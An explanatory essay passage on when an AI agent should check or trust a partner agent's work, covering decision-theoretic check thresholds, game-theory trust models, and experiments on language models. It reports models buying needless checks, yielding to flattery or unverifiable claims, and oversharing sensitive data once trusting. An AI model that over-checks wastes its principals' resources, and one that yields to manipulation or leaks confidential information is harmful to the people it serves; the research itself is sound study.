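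A's average loss doesn't change either. There is a 0.95 chance that trust rises to 0.952 and a 0.05 chance that it falls to 0.905, which average to 0.95. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this in general for an agent that can re-check its stored memories before acting on them. If the agent will take the same action whatever it learns, information can't reduce its expected loss. An agent that scored checks by how much they lowered the risk of a fixed action would therefore never check anything.

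Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports thresholds for stable hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis. Doctors would treat these patients without a test result if the probability of disease was above about 80%. With a common genetic test available, testing makes sense only if that probability is between 8% and 97%. Below 8%, even a positive result would leave the probability under 80%, and above 97%, even a negative result would leave it over 80%. The range is narrower if the test is expensive or harmful.

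The effect of high stakes is less obvious when an agent can also decline to act. Suppose only B can open the filings, so A can't correct a wrong figure. A can leave the figure out of the report, which lowers A's payoff by 4 units. It can also have a second model check the figure against press coverage, which lowers the payoff by 1 unit and gives a verdict with 90% accuracy. If A's trust in B is 0.75, a positive verdict lowers the chance of an error from 0.25 to 0.036, and a negative one raises it to 0.75.

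| Loss from an error | A's best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 9.8 | Use the figure unchecked |
| 9.8 to 72 | Ask the second model |
| Above 72 | Leave the figure out without asking |

If an error would lose A 200 units, including even an approved figure would lose it 7.1 units on average. Omitting the figure loses only 4, so A would omit it whether or not the second model approved it. Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for imperfect checks in general, although a check that itself loses too many units is never worthwhile, whatever the stakes. If a check is perfect and loses few enough units, an agent should keep checking however high the stakes become.

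They also built a program that makes such decisions for an agent and tested it in simulations. In one experiment, they changed only the size of the losses. The program checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It never went ahead with a harmful action in the high-loss cases, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss did so in 64.2% of them. However, someone has to specify the losses for the program, and the harm rates cover only the harms in the simulation.

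Sometimes two checks are useful together even though neither is useful alone. For example, after 18 good figures, finding one error would leave A's trust in B above 0.9, but finding two would reduce it to 0.86. An agent that considers one check at a time would miss the value of doing both. When Wang and colleagues let their program look two checks ahead, the share of safe actions it allowed rose from 17% to 100% in one set of tests, with no increase in harmful ones. The cost of checking rose from 0.06 to 1.21 per case.

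### Checking in order to learn

Under the one-step rule, A decides whether to check each figure as if it were the last. If more figures are coming, a check also improves A's later decisions, so A should keep checking for longer than it would under the rule.

Suppose B has delivered nine good figures and no bad ones. A's trust is 10/11, or 0.909, just high enough for A to stop checking. A would lose 0.91 on average by relying on the next figure, and 0.09 more by checking it. If the figure is right, A's trust rises to 0.917 and A can stop checking with more confidence. If it is wrong, A's trust falls to 0.833 and A should check the rest. Knowing the result reduces A's average loss on each later figure by 0.06, so the extra check is worthwhile if at least two more figures follow.

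Stopping checks too early is hard to correct. A partner that is right only 80% of the time has a 13% chance of getting nine figures in a row right. If A then stops checking, it loses an average of 2 per figure instead of 1. Its trust stays at 0.909 because unchecked figures add nothing to the record, and A may not discover the problem until a client complains. Trusting a good partner too little is easier to correct, because A keeps checking and sees that the work is good.

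Occasional checks offer a compromise. Suppose a sound B makes no errors, but at each figure there is a small chance h that it breaks, after which every figure is wrong. If A checks each figure with probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p wrong figures get through before A notices. The average cost per figure is roughly

$$pc + hL\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which is lowest when p = √(hL/c). If B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking at each figure, A should check one figure in ten, at a total cost of about 0.19 per figure. If the chance is 1 in 100, A should check about one in three. A should choose these figures at random.

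### Trust as a way to save on checking

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a shortcut that spares people from constantly working out what others might do. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) modelled this idea in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, where trusting a partner means no longer spending effort to check what the partner did.

Two agents play a game for an average of 50 rounds. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. An agent has to pay a cost ε to find out whether its partner cooperated. The model has five strategies:

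| Strategy | What the agent does | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | Never |
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Never |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies its partner's last move | Every round |
| Trust-based cooperation | Plays tit-for-tat until its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, then simply cooperates. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently | Every round at first, then with probability p |
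| Trust-based defection | Cooperates until it reaches the same threshold, then always defects | Until it reaches the threshold |

The standard settings are θ = 3, p = 0.25 and ε = 0.25. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate each lose 12.5 of their 50 points to checking. Two trust-based cooperators each check only about 15 times and keep 46.3 points. A trust-based defector can exploit a trust-based cooperator for an average of four rounds before the cooperator catches it. With T = 2, the defector finishes with about 10 points, far fewer than each player earns when two trust-based cooperators meet.

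Perret and colleagues then let strategies compete in a population of 100 agents. Agents tend to copy others that score better, and occasionally one tries something new. They measure a strategy's success by the share of time for which it has taken over the population.

Trust-based cooperation did well in three kinds of game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always earns more in a single round. In the Snowdrift game, an agent does better by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too, but risky if it might not. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) covers an earlier version of the model, limited to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and gives more detail about when trust spreads. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when the cost of a check was no more than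 about 0.3. At higher costs, the population mostly defected. Long relationships favoured trust because they left more time to recover the cost of building it. When interactions were short and the stakes very high, trust-based defectors took over because a single betrayal earned them so much.

Han and colleagues found that trusting agents also had to keep checking occasionally. Those that checked too rarely lost out to exploiters, while those that checked too often spent the effort that trust was meant to save.

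In this model, trust and cooperation are separate. A tit-for-tat player can cooperate in every round without trusting its partner, because it still checks every move. Trust also doesn't always increase cooperation. Perret and colleagues found that adding the two trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when the temptation to defect was high. In the Stag Hunt, trust was common but made little difference unless agents made mistakes. Once cooperation was established there, agents that always cooperated did well without losing any of their payoff to checks.

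Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust by how often an agent declines to pay for a check. This works for any agent whose choices an experimenter can observe, but an agent may also skip checks because it doesn't care about the answer. For example, an agent that always defects never checks, but we wouldn't say it trusts its partner. A fall in checking after a partner has proved reliable is better evidence of trust. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) uses costly checks to measure trust between language models and argues that requiring as much checking as possible "is not a safety policy".

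The model's results on accidental errors need care when applied to A and B. Trust-based cooperation remained fairly common even when 5% of moves were mistakes, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, trust increased cooperation most when the error rate was 2% to 3%. A tit-for-tat player retaliates after every mistake it sees, which can start a long series of defections, while a trusting player often doesn't notice the mistake, which protects the relationship. But A loses 10 whenever it overlooks a wrong figure, and it can correct B's mistakes without retaliating, so A doesn't benefit from overlooking them in the same way. The model also keeps θ and p fixed and doesn't allow an agent to regain lost trust.

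### How well language models make these choices

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests whether language models rely on partners to the right degree. Its 324 scenarios cover 23 categories, such as delegating tasks, resolving conflicting advice and replacing a partner. Each scenario has three decisions in a row. The instructions state how reliable the partners may be, how they may change, what each action reveals and what everything costs. Chu and Huang could therefore calculate the best choice at every point by working backwards from the last decision.

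In one scenario, a partner has to do a job of type X, then one of type Y, then another X. For each job, the model can delegate the work and see whether it succeeds, or pay for a backup that guarantees the result but gives no information about the partner. The partner starts with a 0.72 chance of success at each type of job, but a software update after the first job may change its ability at X. If the first job succeeded, the chance of success on the last one is 0.735, and delegating it costs 3.18 on average, less than the backup's 3.50. If the first job failed, the chance is 0.51, and delegating costs 5.88 on average. The result of the Y job doesn't affect the last decision, because the partner's abilities at X and Y are independent.

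Chu and Huang ran seven models through all the scenarios. The table gives the share in which each model made the best choice at all three stages, and its results in two groups of scenarios:

| Model | Best choice at all three stages | Unnecessary tests bought (of 32) | Accepted a short-term cost to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
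| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

Six of the seven models bought tests they didn't need, 108 in total. Of these, 61 would have had no benefit even if they were free, like A's test of a partner with 18 good figures. Others had some benefit, but less than the fee. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046, yet every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 cases.

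The last column covers scenarios in which the lowest-cost first choice gives the model too little information. In one, the model could follow one adviser's route at an average immediate cost of 1.860, or reserve two advisers' routes for 1.837. Reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, while following one adviser shows whether that adviser was right. That information reduces the expected cost over all three jobs from 9.28 to 8.68.

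Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always took the immediate saving in these scenarios, although it readily paid for explicit tests. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought the useful audit every time but never chose the division of work that would have given it useful information. How often an agent checks would therefore be a misleading measure of how well it judges its partners.

Models also changed their behaviour in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one pair of histories, the best response to a partner's success was to keep the standard contract, and the best response to a failure was to switch to one that rewarded performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bought too much protection in both cases, choosing the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after a failure.

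One possible explanation is that the models estimated their partners' reliability badly. To test this, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities in 24 scenarios. The effect was small for most models. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but made three new mistakes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five new mistakes. Qwen3.8 27B went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, mostly because it gave more valid answers. Of the 39 decisions where it gave a valid answer both with and without the probabilities, only two improved. Invalid answers count as errors and end a scenario, so they also lower its score in the main test. For models that already give valid answers, knowing a partner's exact reliability may not help much if they can't work out how to use it.

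The scenarios are easier than real work in one respect, because the instructions contain everything a model needs to calculate the best choice. In real work, A has to estimate how much harm an error would do, how often its checks miss errors and how quickly B might change. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score doesn't show that it could make those estimates. The scenarios also stop after three decisions, too few for a partner to build a long record or decline gradually. Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, so their results don't show how much a model's choices vary between runs.

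## What have experiments found about trust between language-model agents?

A partner can't build much of a record in three decisions. *Trust Between AI Agents*, the experiment in which Chen measured trust by costly checks, follows teams through a series of games, usually eleven.

### A game in which checks cost coins

Four agents must enter a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent sees only its own puzzle. For the other three puzzles, it sees which agents endorse an answer but not the answer itself. If two agents reach different answers to the same puzzle, the public record shows two competing entries.

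Each agent starts with four coins. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one coin to see another agent's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. An agent that escapes scores the number of coins it has left, and any other agent scores zero.

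Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth is a script, and Chen chooses in advance which games it will answer wrongly. No one tells the other agents about its errors, so they have to infer them from a competing entry or from the death of a volunteer. Each agent carries a running summary of events from one game to the next.

Models differ in how cautious they are before they know anything about their teammates, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself. This version gets the same instructions but no summary, so it treats every game as its first. Chen counts a drop in checks below this baseline as trust. The figures below are for the three tested agents together:

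| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks per game, memory and a reliable partner | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% |

The top four models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, even though its partner was never wrong. GPT-5.4-mini is a borderline case. The paper's results mark its drop as statistically significant, but the methods appendix puts it within the range of chance.

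### Does the drop measure trust?

Chen answers several other explanations by comparing conditions rather than by testing each one separately. If an agent had only learned that checks are expensive, it should cut them whatever its partner's record. Better arithmetic can't explain the drop in checking, because the puzzles change in every game and the agent can't know the scripted agent's answer without paying to see the puzzle. General caution can't explain it either, because the memoryless version is equally cautious. To the objection that the summary might act as an instruction to stop checking, Chen replies that the summary contains the partner's record, and that acting on a partner's record is what trust means here. The same reply applies to the suggestion that agents are only updating probabilities.

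Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro all bought more checks if the scripted agent had failed in the first game than if it had been a perfect partner, so the expense of checks alone doesn't explain their drop in checking. Sonnet bought 2.19 checks per game after such a failure and 2.20 with a perfect partner, so its drop might partly be due to the expense.

It is also unclear whom the agents trusted. Without memory, GPT-5.1 checked the scripted agent only about 0.2 times per game, or about 7% of its checks. With memory, it made 2.4 fewer checks per game, so nearly all the checks it dropped were on other copies of GPT-5.1. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern", which sounds like trust in the team or its routine. The experiment shows that agents check teammates less when things go well, but it gives less evidence that they form a separate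 opinion of each teammate.

### What happened after a failure

The clearest evidence of separate opinions comes from the games in which the scripted agent failed. After one error in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the scripted agent, compared with its usual 7%. Gemini Pro's share rose from 3% to 28%. Opus and Sonnet stayed at about 25%, and Opus checked the whole team more. Chen describes GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro as targeting the culprit, although Gemini Pro's 28% is high only compared with its usual 3%.

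This difference between models depends on the number of failures. Opus and Sonnet also singled out the culprit if it failed twice in a row at the start:

| Games in which the scripted agent failed | Opus: checks per game | Opus: share aimed at the scripted agent | Sonnet: checks per game | Sonnet: share aimed at the scripted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
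| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2.59 | 59% | 2.15 | 45% |
| 4 and 5 | 2.51 | 27% | 2.87 | 39% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

These averages leave out the games in which the scripted agent was wrong. A failure in game 1 prevents trust from forming. After failures in games 4 and 5, which break trust that already exists, both models checked more again, but still less than they did without memory.

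Trust recovered more slowly than it formed. A partner with a clean record earned a large reduction in checks within a few games, but after a failure, most models had not returned to that low level by game 11. Chen also found that two failures in a row caused more lasting suspicion than two failures spread apart. In the table, the total number of checks was almost the same whether the failures came in games 1 and 2 or in games 1 and 5, so the difference was in how the checks were distributed.

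Part of the difference comes from the averaging. When the failures came in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games in the average preceded the second failure. If Opus had aimed 25% of its checks at the scripted agent in those three games and 53% in the other six, its average would have been 44%, which accounts for more than half of the gap between 53% and 37%. The same calculation for Sonnet gives 46%, far above the actual 24%, so the timing of the failures clearly mattered for Sonnet.

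The beta formula can't produce this result, because it counts nine successes and two failures in both cases and gives a trust of 0.77. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, trust after game 11 would be 0.81 if the failures came in games 1 and 2, and 0.79 if they came in games 1 and 5, because the later failure has faded less. Sonnet, however, was more suspicious when the failures were consecutive. Chen suggests that the agents remember their history as a short story, and that two failures in a row fit the story of an unreliable partner better than two isolated ones.

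The effect of a good early record differed between models. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at a partner that had failed in games 4 and 5, compared with 55% if the failures had come in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini Pro aimed a larger share at the partner after the later failures (92% compared with 82% for GPT-5.1, and 43% compared with 21% for Gemini Pro). Chen interprets this increase as lasting suspicion of a partner that betrayed an established record, but the two models also had less time to recover from the later failures.

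### Which teams scored best

GPT-5.1 had the highest score under every schedule, from 3.80 coins per agent with a reliable partner to 2.60 after three early failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash always had the lowest, between 0.69 and 1.17. In the games with a partner that sometimes failed, its agents survived 44% of the time, and 99% of their deaths came in rounds when nobody volunteered. GPT-5.1's agents survived 84% of the time. Their willingness to act also carried a risk, since about a third of their deaths came from wrong passwords.

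The ranking of the other models depended on how reliable the partner was. With a reliable partner, Gemini Pro scored 3.79, almost matching GPT-5.1, and Sonnet scored 3.08. When the partner failed in games 1 and 5, Gemini Pro fell to 1.86 and Sonnet to 2.70.

Chen concludes that models which form trust earn more, but the scores support this only loosely. With a reliable partner, GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.44, more than Opus or Sonnet, although it reduced its checks by less than they did. It had bought few checks to begin with. Once the partner began to fail, GPT-5.4-mini scored less than both.

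The game also penalises hesitation heavily, since someone dies in every round without a volunteer. A doesn't face that penalty if its report is due next week. Chen ran each failure schedule only ten times per model, and the reliable partner only five times, so the differences between models are descriptive. The scripted agent couldn't explain an error or change its behaviour when checked.

Newer models also respond to a partner's record in a different kind of test. Chu and Huang gave seven models 36 pairs of histories that differed only in the evidence about a partner or in how that evidence arose. The best decision differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in the other five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their decisions in every pair. But they sometimes changed them by the wrong amount, so they made the best choice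 for both histories in 97%, 86% and 94% of pairs, respectively.

### Asking, investing and persuading

Economists often measure trust with an investment game like the one between Alice and Bob, in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get back a share of the gain. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) describes the game as capturing voluntary exposure to risk, based on beliefs about the other player. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) reported that language-model agents generally show trust in such games and that GPT-4 behaved similarly to people.

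Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, asked whether different measures of trust agree. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and paired each model with a copy of itself. They tried to build trust in three ways:

- The two copies exchanged three rounds of small talk, for example with jokes, compliments or offers of help.
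- The model received a prewritten friendly conversation as if it had taken part in it.
- The model's instructions described a relationship, such as a long collaboration with the partner.

They also combined the instructions with small talk. Counting all the variations, they had 24 versions.

They then measured trust with a questionnaire, investment games and persuasion. Psychologists developed the questionnaire for couples, and its 18 questions cover how predictable and dependable a partner is and how much faith the respondent has in them. The 36 investment games had budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000. In the persuasion test, the partner argued against the model's usual answer to a contested question or to a comparison of two politicians. The argument was worded identically in every version, so any change in its success came from what preceded it.

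Averaging Buyl and colleagues' results by method gives the following changes, in percentage points, compared with a model that had no conversation or special instructions:

| Method | Stated faith in the partner | Share of $1,000 invested | Changed answers to contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | +10.5 | −2.9 | +17.1 |
| Prewritten conversation | +8.8 | +4.5 | +13.0 |
| Instructions | +3.3 | +10.0 | +11.9 |
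| Instructions and small talk | +10.0 | −0.2 | +21.0 |

Small talk made the models report more faith in their partners but invest slightly less with them. Instructions raised investment the most and stated faith the least. Across the 24 versions, investment at this budget had a correlation of −0.54 with stated faith and −0.42 with predictability. The other 13 correlations between a part of the questionnaire and a behaviour ranged from −0.34 to +0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few versions.

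Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking language models about their trust may be deceptive. Their correlations support a narrower claim: the method that most raises the trust a model reports may not be the one that most affects its behaviour. Because the correlations compare methods of building trust rather than individual agents, they don't show that an agent which reports more trust will act with less. Stated faith and persuasion both rose under all four methods in the table, even though the correlation between them was close to zero.

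One result also suggests that the investment games measure something different from the rest. When instructions told the model only that its partner was another AI, persuasion rose by about 1 point, but investment of the $1,000 budget rose by 12 points. Buyl and colleagues say that knowing the partner is an AI doesn't increase trust by itself, which is true of persuasion but not of investment.

These models are now old, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones. The models' partners had done no work for them, so the experiment is about friendliness and described relationships rather than trust that a partner earns through its record.

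### What each measure can detect

Each measure records something that trust can affect, but other things affect it too:

| Measure | What the experimenter sees | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the model reports about its partner | Politeness, or a tendency to agree |
| Investment game | How much the model puts at risk | Generosity, attitude to risk, the size of the budget |
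| Persuasion | Whether the model gives up its answer | The quality of the argument, a general readiness to yield |
| Paid checks | How many checks the model gives up | The price of a check, trust in other teammates |
| Comparison with the best choice | How much the model loses by its decisions | Skill at planning and arithmetic |

People sometimes send money in an investment game even when the recipient can't return any, which is generosity rather than trust. For A, the most useful measure is the number of paid checks, because A has to decide whether to pay for one. But a low number is good only if B deserves that trust. Chu and Huang can tell whether A checks the right amount because they know the best choice at every point. Chen's measure shows that trust has formed, but not whether it is the right amount.

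Persuasion is the hardest to interpret. Suppose B tells A that various figures are wrong, and B is right half the time. If A accepts 80% of B's correct objections and 20% of the incorrect ones, it is using B's advice well. If it accepts 50% of both, it is gullible. A accepts half of the objections in either case, so the overall rate can't distinguish the two. A also shows trust in B in particular if it accepts B's objections more readily than those of a partner with a worse record.

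*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) found that when users, rather than other agents, put pressure on language-model agents, the agents that readily corrected wrong answers also abandoned right ones. Instructions to be careful mostly made them yield less to everybody, including users who were right. Claims the agents couldn't verify, such as a citation or a credential, influenced them more than forceful wording did.

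By this standard, the effect of small talk in Buyl and colleagues' experiment is closer to gullibility than to well-founded trust, because a joke or a compliment carries no information about whether the partner is right about a contested question. However, many of the questions have no agreed answer, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one. The experiment also compared small talk with no conversation at all, so a neutral conversation might have had some of the same effect.

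An agent may also fail to use a judgment it can make. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, found that six recent models followed both good and bad advisers. When asked to rate the advised action first, though, the models generally scored good advice higher than bad. Robinson and colleagues then added a program that turned these ratings into a running estimate of the adviser's value and compared it with an estimate of the model's own ability. The adviser's record then determined how much its next suggestion counted, as A's tally does for figures. The program removed much of the harm from bad advice and kept most of the benefit from good advice.

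### More success and more exposure

Trust also affects what an agent tells its partner. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied pairs in which one agent held sensitive information and the other needed some of it for a task. For example, an agent planning a budget needs a team's total salary cost, but not each person's pay. They report that, across 1,488 runs with four models, higher trust led to more completed tasks but also to more disclosure than the tasks required.

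The evidence that higher trust increases disclosure is stronger than the evidence that it increases success. The success rates the paper quotes for one model, Llama-3-8B, are identical to that model's rates of excessive disclosure at the same trust levels, so they add little independent support. The disclosure result is partly built in, because Xu and colleagues set the trust level themselves, and a higher setting loosened the rules on what the agent could reveal. They did not test whether an agent becomes careless after another agent earns its trust. Their result is still a warning against letting a single trust score control everything an agent does.

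Chen's experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion, since the team that checked most did worst. But Chen's agents had no secrets to reveal, and Xu and colleagues didn't penalize hesitation in a comparable way. Each experiment penalizes a different mistake, so neither shows how much trust is best in general.

The two results are compatible if an agent decides separately what to check and what to share. Suppose A's trust in B's figures is 0.95. This is above the threshold of 0.9, so A can stop checking them. A could also save 1 unit by sending B its client's whole confidential file instead of preparing an extract, but a leak would lose 100 units. A should therefore send the whole file only if it is more than 99% sure that B would keep it private. At 95%, it should send the extract. Xu and colleagues found that two restrictions on sharing, splitting sensitive information among several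 agents and having another agent supervise disclosure, reduced oversharing at the highest level of trust by about 20% to 50%.

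## Does trust earned on one task justify trust on a different task?

After 18 correct figures, A's trust in B is 0.95 and A no longer checks B's figures. The report also needs a paragraph on whether each company can repay its debts. B already has the filings open, so A considers asking B to write that paragraph.

The argument for extending trust to a new task is that B extracts figures well, so it will interpret them well. This assumes that whatever makes B good at extraction also makes it good at interpretation. B's record can't support that assumption, because it contains only extractions. B may have understood the whole filing, or it may have just found the row labelled "total debt" and copied the number beside it, which is no help in judging whether the debt is affordable. A sees the same 18 correct figures in both cases. Marsh's general trust doesn't address this problem, because it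 gives each agent one value for all situations.

### Tasks as sets of requirements

One way to supply the missing premise is to list the capabilities each task requires. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) does this for a robot that divides work between itself and a person. "Artificial trust" means a robot's trust in another agent. The paper describes a task by the level of each capability it requires, from 0 to 1, and an agent by the levels it has. Trust is the probability that the agent meets every requirement.

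The trustor doesn't know the agent's levels. For each capability i, it keeps a lower bound ℓ<sub>i</sub> and an upper bound u<sub>i</sub>, and treats every value between them as equally likely. If the task requires a level λ<sub>i</sub>, trust is

$$\tau = \prod_i \psi_i, \qquad \psi_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \lambda_i \le \ell_i \\ \dfrac{u_i - \lambda_i}{u_i - \ell_i} & \ell_i < \lambda_i < u_i \\ 0 & \lambda_i \ge u_i \end{cases}$$

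The middle line is the share of the interval that lies above the requirement.

Suppose the two tasks have these requirements:

| Task | Reading filings | Accounting judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Interpretation | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With no evidence, the intervals for B's reading and accounting judgment both run from 0 to 1, so A's trust in B is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for extraction and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for interpretation. In a simple version of the model, a success raises each lower bound to the level the task required. After B succeeds at extraction, its reading lies between 0.7 and 1 and its accounting judgment between 0.1 and 1. A's trust in B is now 1 for extraction but 1 × 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, for interpretation. Another hundred correct extractions would leave trust for interpretation at 0.22, because they all require the same levels of reading and accounting judgment.

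A learns more from B's success at the harder task. If B had started with a correct interpretation, A's trust in B to do extraction would have risen from 0.27 to 0.60.

A trust of 1 assumes that a capable agent never fails, which is unrealistic. Ali and colleagues allow for chance failures and fit the bounds to the success rates the robot observes. They tested the method in simulations of 500 tasks with varying requirements. The team typically completed 77% of them while the robot was still learning what the person could do, compared with 66% when it assigned tasks at random. When the robot knew the person's levels from the start, the team completed 80%.

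The simulations supplied each task's requirements, but in practice A would have to estimate them. Ali and colleagues suggest that comparing tasks may be easier than giving them absolute levels. For example, A might be confident that interpretation needs more accounting judgment than extraction without knowing that it needs a level of 0.8. But A can't just use a person's sense of difficulty, because language models sometimes fail at things people find trivial. The method also can't handle a task that requires a capability missing from the list.

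A single failure doesn't show which capability B lacked, but B's earlier record can help identify it. If B fails at interpretation after many correct extractions, poor reading is an unlikely cause, so A should suspect B's accounting judgment.

The formula multiplies the probabilities because it treats capabilities as independent, and Ali and colleagues advise merging any that are related. If both tasks instead depended on a single ability, with extraction requiring a level of 0.7 and interpretation 0.8, B's success at extraction would give A a trust of 0.2/0.3, or 0.67, for interpretation. The beta formula gives the same value after one correct interpretation. So even if the two tasks depend on exactly the same ability, B's extractions don't bring A's trust for interpretation near 0.9. How close that trust can get to 0.67 depends on how strongly abilities are correlated.

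### Evidence that spreads between similar tasks

Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, use the similarity between tasks instead of a list of capabilities. Their model gives every task its own trust score, and the scores of similar tasks tend to move together. One version uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a whole function from a few observations. The similarity of two tasks x and x′ is

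$$k(x,x') = e^{-d(x,x')^2}$$

where d is a weighted distance between their descriptions. Identical tasks have a similarity of 1, and very different tasks a similarity near 0.

Suppose every score starts at 0, a trust of 0.5, and B's extractions raise its extraction score to 1.5. B's score then rises to 1.2 for a task with a similarity of 0.8 to extraction, and to 0.15 for one with a similarity of 0.1. More extractions make A more certain about B's extraction, but they can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the difference between the tasks.

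Adding each extraction to B's interpretation tally at a discount would be simpler but would lose that uncertainty. If an extraction counted as a tenth of an interpretation, 180 correct extractions would count as 18 correct interpretations, and A's trust in B's interpretations would reach 0.95 even though B had never interpreted anything.

Soh and colleagues developed their model from experiments on trust in robots, in which 32 people watched a real robot do household tasks and a simulated car drive itself. In each setting, participants rated their trust in the robot for three tasks on a seven-point scale, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and then rated their trust for the three tasks again. For household tasks, trust in the robot for an unwatched task of the same kind differed from trust for the watched tasks by an average of 0.28 points. For a different kind of task, the difference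 was 1.78 points. Trust for the different kind still changed after the demonstrations, but by less.

Trust also spread more easily from hard tasks to easy ones. Among people who had watched the car succeed, the difference in trust averaged 1.25 points when the other task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder. Similarity between the tasks can't explain this, because it is the same in both directions. Soh and colleagues therefore gave the model imaginary earlier experiences, which let it start with less trust for difficult tasks. For household tasks left out of its training, their best model predicted people's trust with an average error of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.20 for a model with one trust value for all tasks.

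These results show how people extend trust, but they don't show whether that trust is justified. The researchers programmed each success and failure in advance and didn't test whether the robot could do the other tasks.

An artificial trustor would need a different measure of task similarity. Soh and colleagues calculated theirs from the words in the task descriptions, and their model predicted a trust of 0.83 in the robot's ability to "Navigate to the moon". Under the same method, "extract the debt figures from the filing" and "explain the debt figures in the filing" would probably score as very similar. A should instead compare agents' results on the two tasks. If it has used twenty agents for both, it can check whether those that extracted well also explained well.

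A can also test B directly. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2023), in *Artificial Trust for Decision-Making in Human-AI Teamwork*, say that their main difficulty in modelling a machine's trust in people is the lack of a true measure of human trustworthiness to compare it with. A can come closer to such a measure of B's ability by giving B questions with known answers, as many times as it is willing to pay for.

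### How general is ability?

Few trustors have records of twenty agents on both tasks, but AI developers and researchers publish many models' scores on benchmarks (standard tests). Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. If models' scores are strongly correlated across tasks, a model's success on one task is evidence about how it will do on others.

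AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that, of two models, the one that does better on one benchmark also does better on the other about three times in four. For 0.79, the figure is about four in five.

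Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, which raises the correlations. A is more likely to choose between models released a few months apart, and their rankings may agree less across tests. Epoch AI also warns that some of the correlations are based on only a few models.

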